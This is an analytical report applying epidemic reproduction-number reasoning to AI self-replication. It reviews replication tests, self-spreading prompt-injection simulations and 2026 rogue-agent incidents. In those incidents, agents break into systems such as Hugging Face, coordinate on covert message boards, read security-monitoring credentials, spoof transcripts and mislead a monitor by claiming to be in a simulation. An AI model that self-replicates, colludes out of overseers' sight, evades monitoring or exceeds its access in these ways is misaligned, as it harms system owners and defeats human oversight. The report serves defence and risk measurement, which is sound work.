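# What incident data would reveal AI replicators nearing self-sustaining spread

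## When does the spread of AI copies become self-sustaining?

An AI replicator is an AI system that makes working copies of itself, or of the instructions that define it, without authorization. Most of these systems are agents, which consist of a language model joined to a program, called the harness, that lets the model run commands and use accounts over many steps. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR all treat self-replication as a key capability in scenarios where people lose control of AI. The worry is that stopping a program that has spread requires finding and disabling every copy, whereas anybody with access can switch off a single misbehaving program.

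Copies stop running when defenders find them, stolen passwords expire, or the money for computing runs out. If each copy produces more than one working successor on average before then, the population can grow without further help. It dies out if the average is below one, however alarming any single copy looked. Epidemiologists have long studied the same threshold in infectious disease, and most of the concepts below come from them.

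### What can spread, and the traces it leaves

People use the phrase "self-replicating AI" for three rather different things, and an investigator would look for each in a different place.

A replicator can carry its own model with it. A language model's weights are files of billions of numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who has the weights of an openly released model can run it without asking the developer. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, an agent broke into a deliberately vulnerable server, copied over the weights, the software that runs them, the harness and its own prompt, and started the copy, which could then attack another machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a similar test on an isolated virtual network, with a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU).

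Copying of this sort is hard to hide from whoever owns the hardware. One of the models that Air and colleagues used has 27 billion parameters, so copying it means moving about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the receiving machine then needs a powerful GPU for as long as the copy runs. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a fictional scenario that branches off from the earlier *AI 2027*, describes a cloud company noticing several accounts that buy a lot of computing with cryptocurrency and run unusually heavy workloads. But the model's developer may see nothing, because the copy runs locally and never contacts the developer's servers. A minority of the agents in the experiment downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and such a download would leave a record there.

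An agent can also copy only the text files that hold its instructions and memory, and run the copy by calling a commercial model over the internet. Those files may come to some tens of kilobytes, around a millionth of the size of the weights above, so nobody is likely to notice the transfer. But every step the copy takes passes through the model company's servers under some account, and somebody pays for it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists stolen API keys (the credentials software uses to access a commercial model) among the means by which a population of agents could add members. Evidence would appear in the model company's logs, in an unexpected bill to the key's owner, and in the hosting company's sign-up records. The model company can also cut the account off, which no one can do to weights that are already public, but it first has to tell these calls apart from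 a large volume of legitimate automated traffic.

A self-spreading prompt is malicious text that reaches a legitimately run agent, changes what the agent does, and causes it to pass the text on. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports such an attack among agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. An earlier demonstration, Morris II, used email assistants. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a looser version, in which an unsafe plan travels through messages, shared files, tool outputs or any service that several agents can write to. They tested whether agents adopt such a plan when they inherit it, but say they did not demonstrate a cascade running on its own. Because no new system starts up, there is no bulk transfer, new account or unexplained GPU to find, and investigators have to work from the message logs, the agents'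 memory files and any strange actions that follow.

Air and colleagues call self-spreading prompts a different threat model from models that copy themselves. The distinction clearly matters for searching logs, but it matters much less for calculating spread, provided everyone agrees on what to count.

### Copies, introductions and chains

Crawley and Tanaka count active systems that can help to add further ones. An unused weights file on a disk doesn't count. A system that moves to a new machine and shuts down on the old one adds nothing to the total, and a controller with ten subagents counts once if they act as one system. An existing agent that joins the population does count, so the scheme also covers self-spreading prompts. For surveillance, the count should include only unauthorized copies, meaning running copies that neither the developer nor the owner of the machine approved. In a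 hijacked agent, the copy is the set of malicious instructions running in it.

Some unauthorized copies have no unauthorized parent. A person launches one on purpose, or one escapes from a test or from a product in ordinary use. We call these copies introductions, and we call an introduction and all its descendants a chain. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, make the same distinction for diseases that jump from animals to people. Each of their chains begins with someone infected from outside the human population, and everyone later in the chain caught the infection from another person. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent that originates an unsafe strategy from one that adopts it from another agent. They note that you can't infer how far each instance will spread from how often agents originate such strategies.

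Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith also distinguish chains from clusters, which are cases close together in time and place, because one cluster can contain several introductions. Likewise, if someone launches fifty AI copies in an afternoon, that is fifty introductions, and finding all fifty is not yet evidence that any of them can copy itself.

### The threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new working copies that one copy makes before its removal. Start with one introduction. On average it makes R copies, those make R² between them, the next generation has R³, and so on, so that the expected size of the whole chain is

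1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. At R = 0.5 the mean chain has 2 copies, counting the introduction itself. At 0.9 it has 10 and at 0.95 it has 20. At R = 1 the sum no longer settles on any finite number, and that is the threshold. Below it, spread needs a steady supply of introductions. Above it, spread can continue without any.

The distribution behind these means is very lopsided. If copying and removal both happen at steady rates throughout a copy's life, the share of introductions that make no copies is 1/(1 + R). Even at R = 0.9 that is about 53%, and the mean of 10 comes from a minority of long chains. Someone who looked at a handful of incidents might well see only isolated copies and not realize how close the threshold was.

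Chance can also end a chain when R is above 1, since even a copy with excellent prospects may lose its machine soon after it starts. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives the probability that n separate introductions all die out by luck, when R is above 1, as 1/Rⁿ. At R = 1.25 that is 80% for one introduction, 33% for five and 11% for ten. The formula assumes the same steady rates; if every copy lasted exactly the same length of time, the figure for one introduction would be nearer 63%. Either way, the first chain or two after R crosses 1 will probably die out, just as earlier chains did. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith likewise note that when the data are few, a record in which every chain died out is compatible with an R somewhat above 1.

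### Copying rate times lifetime

R is the average rate at which a running copy makes successful copies, multiplied by its takedown time. Different people control these two quantities. Takedown time is how long a copy runs before a defender removes it or its stolen credit runs out. If a copy makes one successful copy every four days on average, a takedown time of three days gives an R of 3/4 = 0.75, and five days gives 5/4 = 1.25. R reaches the threshold of 1 when the takedown time equals the average interval between successful copies.

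| Mean takedown time (one successful copy every 4 days) | R | Mean chain size | Expected copies from 10 introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 days | 0.75 | 4 | 40 |
| 3.6 days | 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 3.8 days | 0.95 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 days | 1.25 | no finite mean | no finite mean |

Going from 3.6 to 3.8 days, a difference of less than five hours, doubles the mean chain. The AI is the same in every row. If defenders respond a little more slowly, perhaps because they have more cases, R can cross the threshold without any improvement in the models.

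Crawley and Tanaka reach the same condition with a different model, in which each agent makes one attempt per interval of time. An attempt succeeds with probability p, a success adds κ new agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears in each interval. An agent therefore adds κp agents per interval and lasts 1/μ intervals on average, so R = κp/μ, and the population grows only if p is larger than μ/κ. If a success adds two agents and a quarter of all agents disappear per interval, the success rate must exceed 12.5% for the population to grow. A laboratory test of copying success measures something like p. Telling whether a model is above the threshold also requires κ and μ, which depend on how much computing each success yields and how quickly defenders act. This calculation assumes that agents work alone, but Crawley and Tanaka are mainly concerned with agents that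 collaborate, whose success rate, and therefore R, may rise with their number.

How fast copies spread depends on R and on the generation time, the average time from the start of a copy to the start of the copies it makes. If each copy makes another every four days and has a lifetime of five days, R is 1.25, and a large population grows by about 5% a day and doubles in roughly two weeks. If those times were in hours instead of days, R would still be 1.25, but the population would double in about 14 hours. A generation time that short is conceivable, because a chain of three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes in the tests by Air and colleagues, though the target machines were set up to be easy to break into.

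In Ånestrand's scenario of self-sustaining spread, rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open model, and number about 100,000 by that November. The scenario isn't based on an observed outbreak, but its numbers aren't outlandish. A single lineage that avoided early extinction and doubled every two weeks would reach 100,000 in a little under eight months, and in the scenario many people launch copies at once, which would shorten that time.

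### Why a rising count proves little

The number of unauthorized copies found each month is a poor guide to how close spread is to becoming self-sustaining. Below the threshold, the expected total is the number of introductions multiplied by the mean chain size, so ten introductions at R = 0.5 give 20 copies. If the total later climbs to 100, R may have risen to 0.9 with introductions unchanged, which would be close to an emergency. Introductions may instead have risen from 10 to 50 while R stayed at 0.5, in which case every chain still dies out as quickly as before and the problem is the people launching them. A more diligent search would also raise the count, even if R and the number of introductions stayed the same.

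Disease surveillance has faced this ambiguity. Reported human monkeypox became about 20 times more common after smallpox was eradicated in the late 1970s. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith explain that the virus could have been spreading more easily between people, or more people could have been catching it from animals. The total number of cases isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Measles in Iran is a clearer example because investigators recorded which infections came from abroad. Each chain of transmission starts with exactly one imported case, so the share of cases that were not imported is an estimate of R. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* uses this method to estimate R at 0.79 for 2014 to 2016. Between 2014 and 2015, imported cases rose from 33 to 115 and total cases roughly quadrupled, but the imported share only fell from 24% to 21%, so the estimate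 of R barely changed (0.76 to 0.79). In 2016, total cases fell below 100 and only 9 were imported. That was 10% of the total, which gives an R of 0.90, but I would not rely on an estimate based on so few imported cases.

 

Whether records of AI replicators can show R nearing 1 depends partly on how R changes. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a pathogen that adapts to people in steps, under two assumptions. In the gradual version, R passes through 0.9 on its way to 2, and large outbreaks that die out on their own give some warning. In the abrupt version, R starts at 0, gets no higher than 0.1 with the early adaptations, and jumps to 2 with the last one. In one such run, 6,173 introductions died out before the pathogen took off, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks exceeded two cases. A replicator's R could plausibly rise gradually, as takedown times lengthen week by week, or abruptly, if the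 release of a more capable open model raises the copying rate overnight.

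## How well can AI systems copy themselves in tests?

Tests of self-replication show how much a single new model can raise the copying rate, and so whether R is likely to climb gradually or jump. They don't show whether a system would copy itself unprompted, because in each test the researchers either told the agent to copy itself or planted the text that made it do so. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, which reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

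### Success per attempt

The early tests did not require AI systems to break into another machine. Researchers at Fudan University reported that agents running on two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. A critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, notes that these copies went onto a separate filesystem and that the statistics had gaps. Air and colleagues summarize a 2025 test by Pan and colleagues in which a smaller Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time when it had direct access to the target machine.

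RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, splits replication into separate skills such as obtaining computing power, getting the weights out and starting a copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of its 20 families of tasks. But the score counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would score above 50%. R depends on how often a single attempt at the whole sequence succeeds, which RepliBench did not test.

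Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, did run the whole sequence. They gave the agent the address of a server with one planted weakness, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Working copies, out of runs without a refusal | Success rate | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
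| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The 95% intervals are about 2–18% for Opus 4 and 65–90% for Opus 4.6.

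Opus 4 already took full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights across in only 8 and had a working copy at the end of 2. Opus 4.5 usually managed the transfer and then failed to get the copy to respond. Most of the improvement was therefore in work close to ordinary systems administration, which AI companies train their models to do for legitimate reasons.

Refusals matter if the worry is a product that escapes in ordinary use, but less so if the worry is a deliberate attacker, since Air and colleagues found them inconsistent and easy to bypass.

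A group led from the University of Toronto tested a worm on a whole network instead of a single server. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports 15 seven-day runs on 33 virtual machines, which included Linux servers, Windows systems and connected devices. The worm used an unmodified open model from 2025. Across all runs, it made 954 attempts, found the right weakness in 785, gained administrator access in 346 and left a working copy in 306, or 32%. The tasks differ too much to compare this rate with the similar one for Qwen3.6-27B above.

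Breaking into machines was harder for the worm than copying itself. Once it controlled a machine, it copied itself 88% of the time, because the researchers had built tools that did most of the installation. For Opus 4, which had only a command line, copying was harder than breaking in. Success rates therefore depend on the harness as well as the model, and someone who writes a better harness can raise R without a better model.

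On average, each run reached 20.4 of the 33 machines (62%). That is about twice the success rate per attempt, because later copies retried machines where earlier copies had failed. In the main runs, however, the copies sent their queries to a shared pool of GPUs provided by the researchers. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU in 69% of 32 attempts.

Both experiments needed data-centre GPUs to run the model. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, an open model, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had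 removed some security barriers. No other open model tested completed the sequence, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

So far, the models that fit comfortably on a cheap device can't reliably copy themselves. Anthropic has also tried running larger models on cheap hardware. Cybernews reports that 15 TV boxes together ran a relatively large model, though slowly. A nine-billion-parameter model ran on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

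Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Opus results give some reason to doubt that a smooth trend is the right guide, since success rose by ten percentage points between the first two releases and by 65 points between the next two. The forecast could easily be wrong by many months in either direction. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with the open ones it is warning about, which is a reason to want somebody else to repeat the measurements, though not evidence against them. According to Gulf News, Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a rogue system spreading across real household devices.

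### Time per generation

Air and colleagues ran a three-hop chain in 2 hours and 41 minutes, starting on a rented machine in Canada and going through the United States and Finland to India. Qwen3.6-27B exploited a different weakness at each hop, and each copy launched the next attack without help. The researchers stopped the chain while the last copy was still working. Each hop took a little under an hour, but every machine already held the address of the next target, so the copies spent none of that time searching for one.

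A completed chain is also weak evidence of how often chains complete. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers restarted the agent at each stage from a saved copy of the machine it had captured. Success rates were 19%, 9% and 6% at the three hops. With one attempt at each hop, the agent would complete all three about once in 900 tries. The targets differed from hop to hop, so the falling rates don't necessarily mean the copies got worse.

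Palisade also built a public simulator, described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. It chains together the measured success rates and times, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In one scenario, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes, which leaves almost no time for anyone to remove a copy. The researchers call the figure an upper limit because the test machines had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack.

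Another reason to discount the simulator's figure is that the copies don't inherit Opus's success rate. Opus has no access to its own weights, so in the experiment it installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeds 19% of the time, compared with 81% for Opus. At 50 minutes per hop, a population in which every copy succeeds 81% of the time grows to about 5,000 in twelve hours, which is in the region of the simulator's figure. If the original Opus agent keeps succeeding 81% of the time but its Qwen descendants succeed only 19% of the time, the total is about 50.

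The Toronto worm was much slower, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The runs reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most, which implies less than a day and a half per generation along the longest line of descent. Anthropic's replicators might also be slow, with their numbers taking days to double, according to Gulf News. At three days per doubling, growing from one copy to 13,000 would take about six weeks.

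These differences determine how much warning a defender gets. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, the Toronto worm would go through about seven generations, and a chain at Palisade's pace would go through nearly 300 generations if it never ran out of targets.

Measuring how fast a program spreads when targets are plentiful requires looking at the early copies separately. Dividing all the copies made in the Toronto tests by the number of systems that could have made them understates R. An average run had 20.4 copies plus the starting agent, so this calculation gives 20.4/21.4, or 0.95. That is just below the threshold of 1, even though nobody was removing the worm and it was filling the network. The calculation gives a number slightly below 1 for any large outbreak with a single starting point, because every copy except the original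 has exactly one parent. The method used for measles in Iran has the same weakness, and is safe only where most chains have died out for lack of transmission.

### An R measured by counting

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests self-spreading prompts on simulated personal assistants, each with its own user and private memory. The assistants never contact each other, but their users exchange reports, notes and other files. When an assistant reads a poisoned file, an instruction from it is stored in the assistant's memory. The assistant then puts the instruction into files it writes later, and the next assistant to read one of those files may store it too.

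The largest simulations had 30 assistants and ran for up to 60 time steps, starting from three poisoned files. The researchers ran three of these simulations with each of four models. The instruction reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four, and at least 90% with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

For each infected assistant, the researchers identified the last file it had read from an infected source and treated that file's author as the parent. R is the average number of children per infected assistant. They also estimated the dispersion, k, which measures how unevenly the children are distributed. A small k means most copies have no children and a few have many. The steady rates of copying and removal assumed in the previous section correspond to k = 1, and a very large k means the number of children varies between copies no more than it would by chance.

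| Model | R for assistants infected by step 15 (number of assistants) | R for steps 16–30 | Dispersion k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 (19) | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 (25) | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 (30) | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 (29) | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| All four | 1.66 (103) | not reported | 0.79 |

R was above 1 for every model at the start and below 1 later, as uninfected assistants became scarce. The later figures are also somewhat too low, because assistants infected near the end of a run had little time to infect others.

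Spread was uneven with three of the four models. Over all 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. This unevenness affects how many incidents investigators would need to estimate R with any confidence. A single assistant can also distort the estimate. One assistant running Kimi-K2.6 infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.1.

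The median time from one infection to the next was about 10 steps. This can't be converted into hours or days because it mostly reflects how often the simulation gave each assistant a turn.

The values of R also depend on the schedule of contacts, which the researchers wrote. In a set of smaller simulations, an assistant that read an infected file took up the instruction between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18–55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected, so contact was the main limit on spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* does count who infected whom. Caution is more important when someone projects R for an attack like AgentWorm, which travels through group messages and configuration files, by multiplying a success rate per contact by an assumed number of contacts.

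The researchers also selected for attacks that spread, revising the poisoned text for each model until it reached a second assistant in more than half of the development runs. This took 109 runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost and left it out of the results. An early R above 1 therefore partly reflects how they selected the attack. It indicates what a determined attacker could achieve against these models, but is much weaker evidence about a malicious prompt picked at random.

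The main version of the attack relied on a server run by the attacker to put a clean copy of the text into each new file. In a version without the server, infected assistants left the text out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. The later figures come from few files, but they suggest that R would fall from one generation to the next. Defenders could therefore slow the spread by blocking the server.

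Infected files also make it hard to tell when a chain is over. Clearing an assistant's memory ends that copy, but files the assistant has already written can start new ones, including in the same assistant. One file was still infecting new readers 41 steps after an assistant wrote it. In another run, a line of infections produced nothing for 23 steps, then infected five more assistants. An investigator who declared that chain over during the gap would have underestimated its size, and therefore R.

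### From the laboratory to the open internet

None of these experiments measures R on the open internet. In the Toronto network, every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and could reach every other machine, and no defender was active. Palisade's servers had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and they stored passwords where real web applications rarely keep them. O'Reilly, an outside expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, made the same point about the planted weaknesses. Air and colleagues don't dispute it, and they expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable GPUs.

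The tests can still narrow down a prior, meaning an estimate made before incident data arrive and then corrected by them. Suppose that a copy attacks one machine at a time. Then

R = (takedown time ÷ time per attempt) × s × f

where f is the fraction of attempts that meet a target as easy as the laboratory ones, and s is the success rate against such targets. Palisade's experiment supplies s and a time per attempt of about 50 minutes. Setting R to 1 gives the value of f at which spread would become self-sustaining.

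| Success rate s against an easy target | f needed for R = 1 if copies last 1 day | f needed for R = 1 if copies last 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Opus 4) | 63% | 6.3% |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-5.4) | 10% | 1.0% |
| 81% (Opus 4.6) | 4.3% | 0.43% |

The required fractions in the right-hand column are worryingly small. If copies lasted 10 days, a replicator as capable as Qwen3.6-27B would need only one in every hundred targets it tried to be easy. But 10 days is the median detection time for ordinary intrusions, and the owner of an expensive GPU may well notice sooner that something else is using it. Nobody knows the actual fraction, f, but it is probably very small for servers with large GPUs. It would be larger for badly secured household devices if a capable model could run on them.

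The value of f is also unlikely to stay constant. It falls as a replicator uses up the easy targets within reach, as happened in the Toronto network, and rises when someone publishes a weakness that owners haven't yet patched. The Toronto worm used published advisories to gain administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with weaknesses disclosed after its model's training. The formula also assumes that every failed attempt takes a full 50 minutes, but an agent might reject an unsuitable machine in seconds. That would let it try many more machines and lower the f it needs.

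According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts worry more about criminals using such agents than about AI going out of control on its own. More criminal use would mean more introductions. It could also raise R if criminals lengthened the takedown time by hiding their copies better, but the Toronto group deliberately didn't try to hide its copies.

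Because f and the takedown time are so uncertain, a prior for R based on these experiments has to range from far below the threshold to well above it. For example, at f = 1%, R is about 0.1 for Qwen3.6-27B if copies last one day, and about 2.3 for a replicator with Opus 4.6's success rate if copies last ten days.

Relative changes are more informative, because R is proportional to s if all else stays the same. Success in Palisade's test rose fivefold between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If an open model made the same jump and its copies inherited the ability, an R of 0.2 would rise to about 1 within three months. At an R of 0.2, five in six introductions produce no copies and the mean chain has 1.25 members, so incident records from just before the model's release would look reassuring.

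## What has been seen outside replication tests, and how long did it take to notice?

Searches of the news and the general web, with results up to 24 November 2026, found no confirmed case of an AI system copying itself across the open internet without authorization. The searches did not cover incident databases, research preprints or malware analysts' reports, where a first case could well appear before it reached the newspapers.

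Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*, an article on Anthropic's October experiments, also treats such spread as a risk under study, not as something known to have happened. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says that it is reasonable to consider the possibility but that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

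There have also been false alarms. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

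A count of zero is no evidence about R, because estimating R requires introductions whose descendants someone has counted. If nobody has yet launched or lost control of a capable replicator, the record would be empty whether R were 0.2 or 2. Some chains may also have escaped notice. If each chain had a one-in-ten chance of being recorded, there would be a 59% chance that all five of five chains went unrecorded.

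### Rogue agents as a test of detection

The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 give some idea of how likely people are to notice a replicator, and how long it might take them. None of the incidents was self-replication. People started the agents, mostly for training or testing, and the agents then acted on other people's systems without permission. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), for example, the company's Claude models broke into three organisations but never copied themselves out of the test environment. Still, the people who had to notice these incidents will probably also have to notice a replicator, using similar logs.

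In two of the incidents, OpenAI agents used message boards to cooperate. One group broke into Hugging Face in July. Another had been writing since May on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* mentions a third case, in which an OpenAI agent allegedly accessed non-public data from Australia's Medicare health programme in June. OpenAI reportedly learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September, and the prime minister announced a forensic inquiry.

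The table gives the delay from the start of each incident. Where only the month of an event is known, the delay is a range.

| Incident | Start | First to notice | Time to first notice | Time until the developer or tester knew | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 24 May | A moderator of the wiki | 9 days | About 28 days (inferred) | 103 days |
| Hugging Face | 8 July | Hugging Face | At most 8 days | 12 days | 8 days for the attack, 13 for OpenAI's role |
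| Medicare | June | OpenAI (reportedly) | 1–3 months | 1–3 months | 2–4 months (to the government) |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three breaches | April | Anthropic | 12–16 weeks | 12–16 weeks | 13–17 weeks |
| Anthropic, fourth breach | January | Anthropic | 6–8 months | 6–8 months | 7–8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July | The institute | At most 5 weeks | At most 5 weeks | At most 5 weeks |

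### What developers found in their own logs

OpenAI had several chances to notice before its agents reached Hugging Face. According to its technical report on the incident, agents left notes for each other on an internal package server from mid-May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline. OpenAI resumed evaluations two days later, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

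The alerts came early enough, but nobody connected them. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the message board or what it meant. The table lists a 12-day delay for OpenAI, counting from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access. Counting from 26 May would make the delay 55 days.

A developer also cannot assume that its own records are intact. The agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher later spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Of the transcripts they examined, 7% were spoofed, according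 to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The delay was longer at Anthropic simply because nobody was looking. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and had found all three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 evaluation runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

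The search also missed a fourth breach, which dated from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had searched only runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff came across another set of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth breach was in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The first search had therefore caught three of the four known incidents. Estimating the detection fraction from a search like this requires knowing which logs it left out.

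More frequent reviews would help only up to a point. Each of these runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a breach could be over before the next day's review. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, and the ones that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case. In that run, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

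The UK's AI Security Institute was quicker to report a problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for tests in July and reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorized actions. People who know that a model is online have more reason to check what it does there. An article quoted by Willison (2026) describes Gemini entering three companies' systems in May, during tests by the contractor Irregular. Google confirmed this only months later.

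All these discoveries depended on logs held by a developer or tester. No such logs exist for a replicator that runs an open model on stolen machines, so the machines' owners or outsiders would have to notice it.

### What the victims noticed

Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did. The worst of it came between 11 and 13 July, when agents ran their own code on 41 production servers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack and announced it by 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The company recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026).

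It took another four days to work out whose agents they were, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July without realizing that its own agents had carried it out. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

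Hugging Face was an easy case to detect, however, because it is a technology company and about 700 agents took part in the attack. The first few copies in a chain would look more like the breaches in Anthropic's tests, where a single instance worked alone. Anthropic managed to contact two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

In a more recent case, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics benchmark, on 20 October. Trajectory Labs, which ran the agents as an experiment, identified them as Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI could not confirm this. Epoch AI noticed the activity and opened a channel for the agents to contact its staff, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. In three hours it logged 36,411 requests to a test address and 487 messages. Press reports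 followed on 16 November.

Some defenders remove the problem without learning what it was. In one incident that Anthropic found, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 computers. This was the fastest response in any of these incidents, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review weeks later. On DseWiki, a moderator started deleting the agents' pages on 2 June, nine days after they first appeared, apparently taking them for ordinary spam. The number of edits rose sharply two weeks later.

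Responses like these shorten the takedown time and so lower R, even if nobody understands what happened. But unless the defender reports what they removed, the copy won't be included in incident counts.

### What outside researchers found

The public learned about DseWiki on 4 September from Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. After the Hugging Face attack, they looked for other traces of AI agents on the internet by asking a language model what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, then checking those. They found about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 self-chosen names, including about 13,000 edits to the wiki in the week from 16 June.

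Von Arx and colleagues also found visits to the wiki from internet addresses registered to OpenAI's headquarters, starting on 21 June. The agents stopped the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The 28 days in the table are inferred from this timing. Reuters, quoted in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which sounds later than June. Both could be true if the employees who visited the wiki didn't tell senior staff.

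If the June date is right, someone at OpenAI knew about the incident 75 days before the public did. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it and did not say when it found out. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. The European Commission has received OpenAI's report on the incident but would not give the date. For outsiders trying to estimate R, a developer's silence has the same effect as slow detection.

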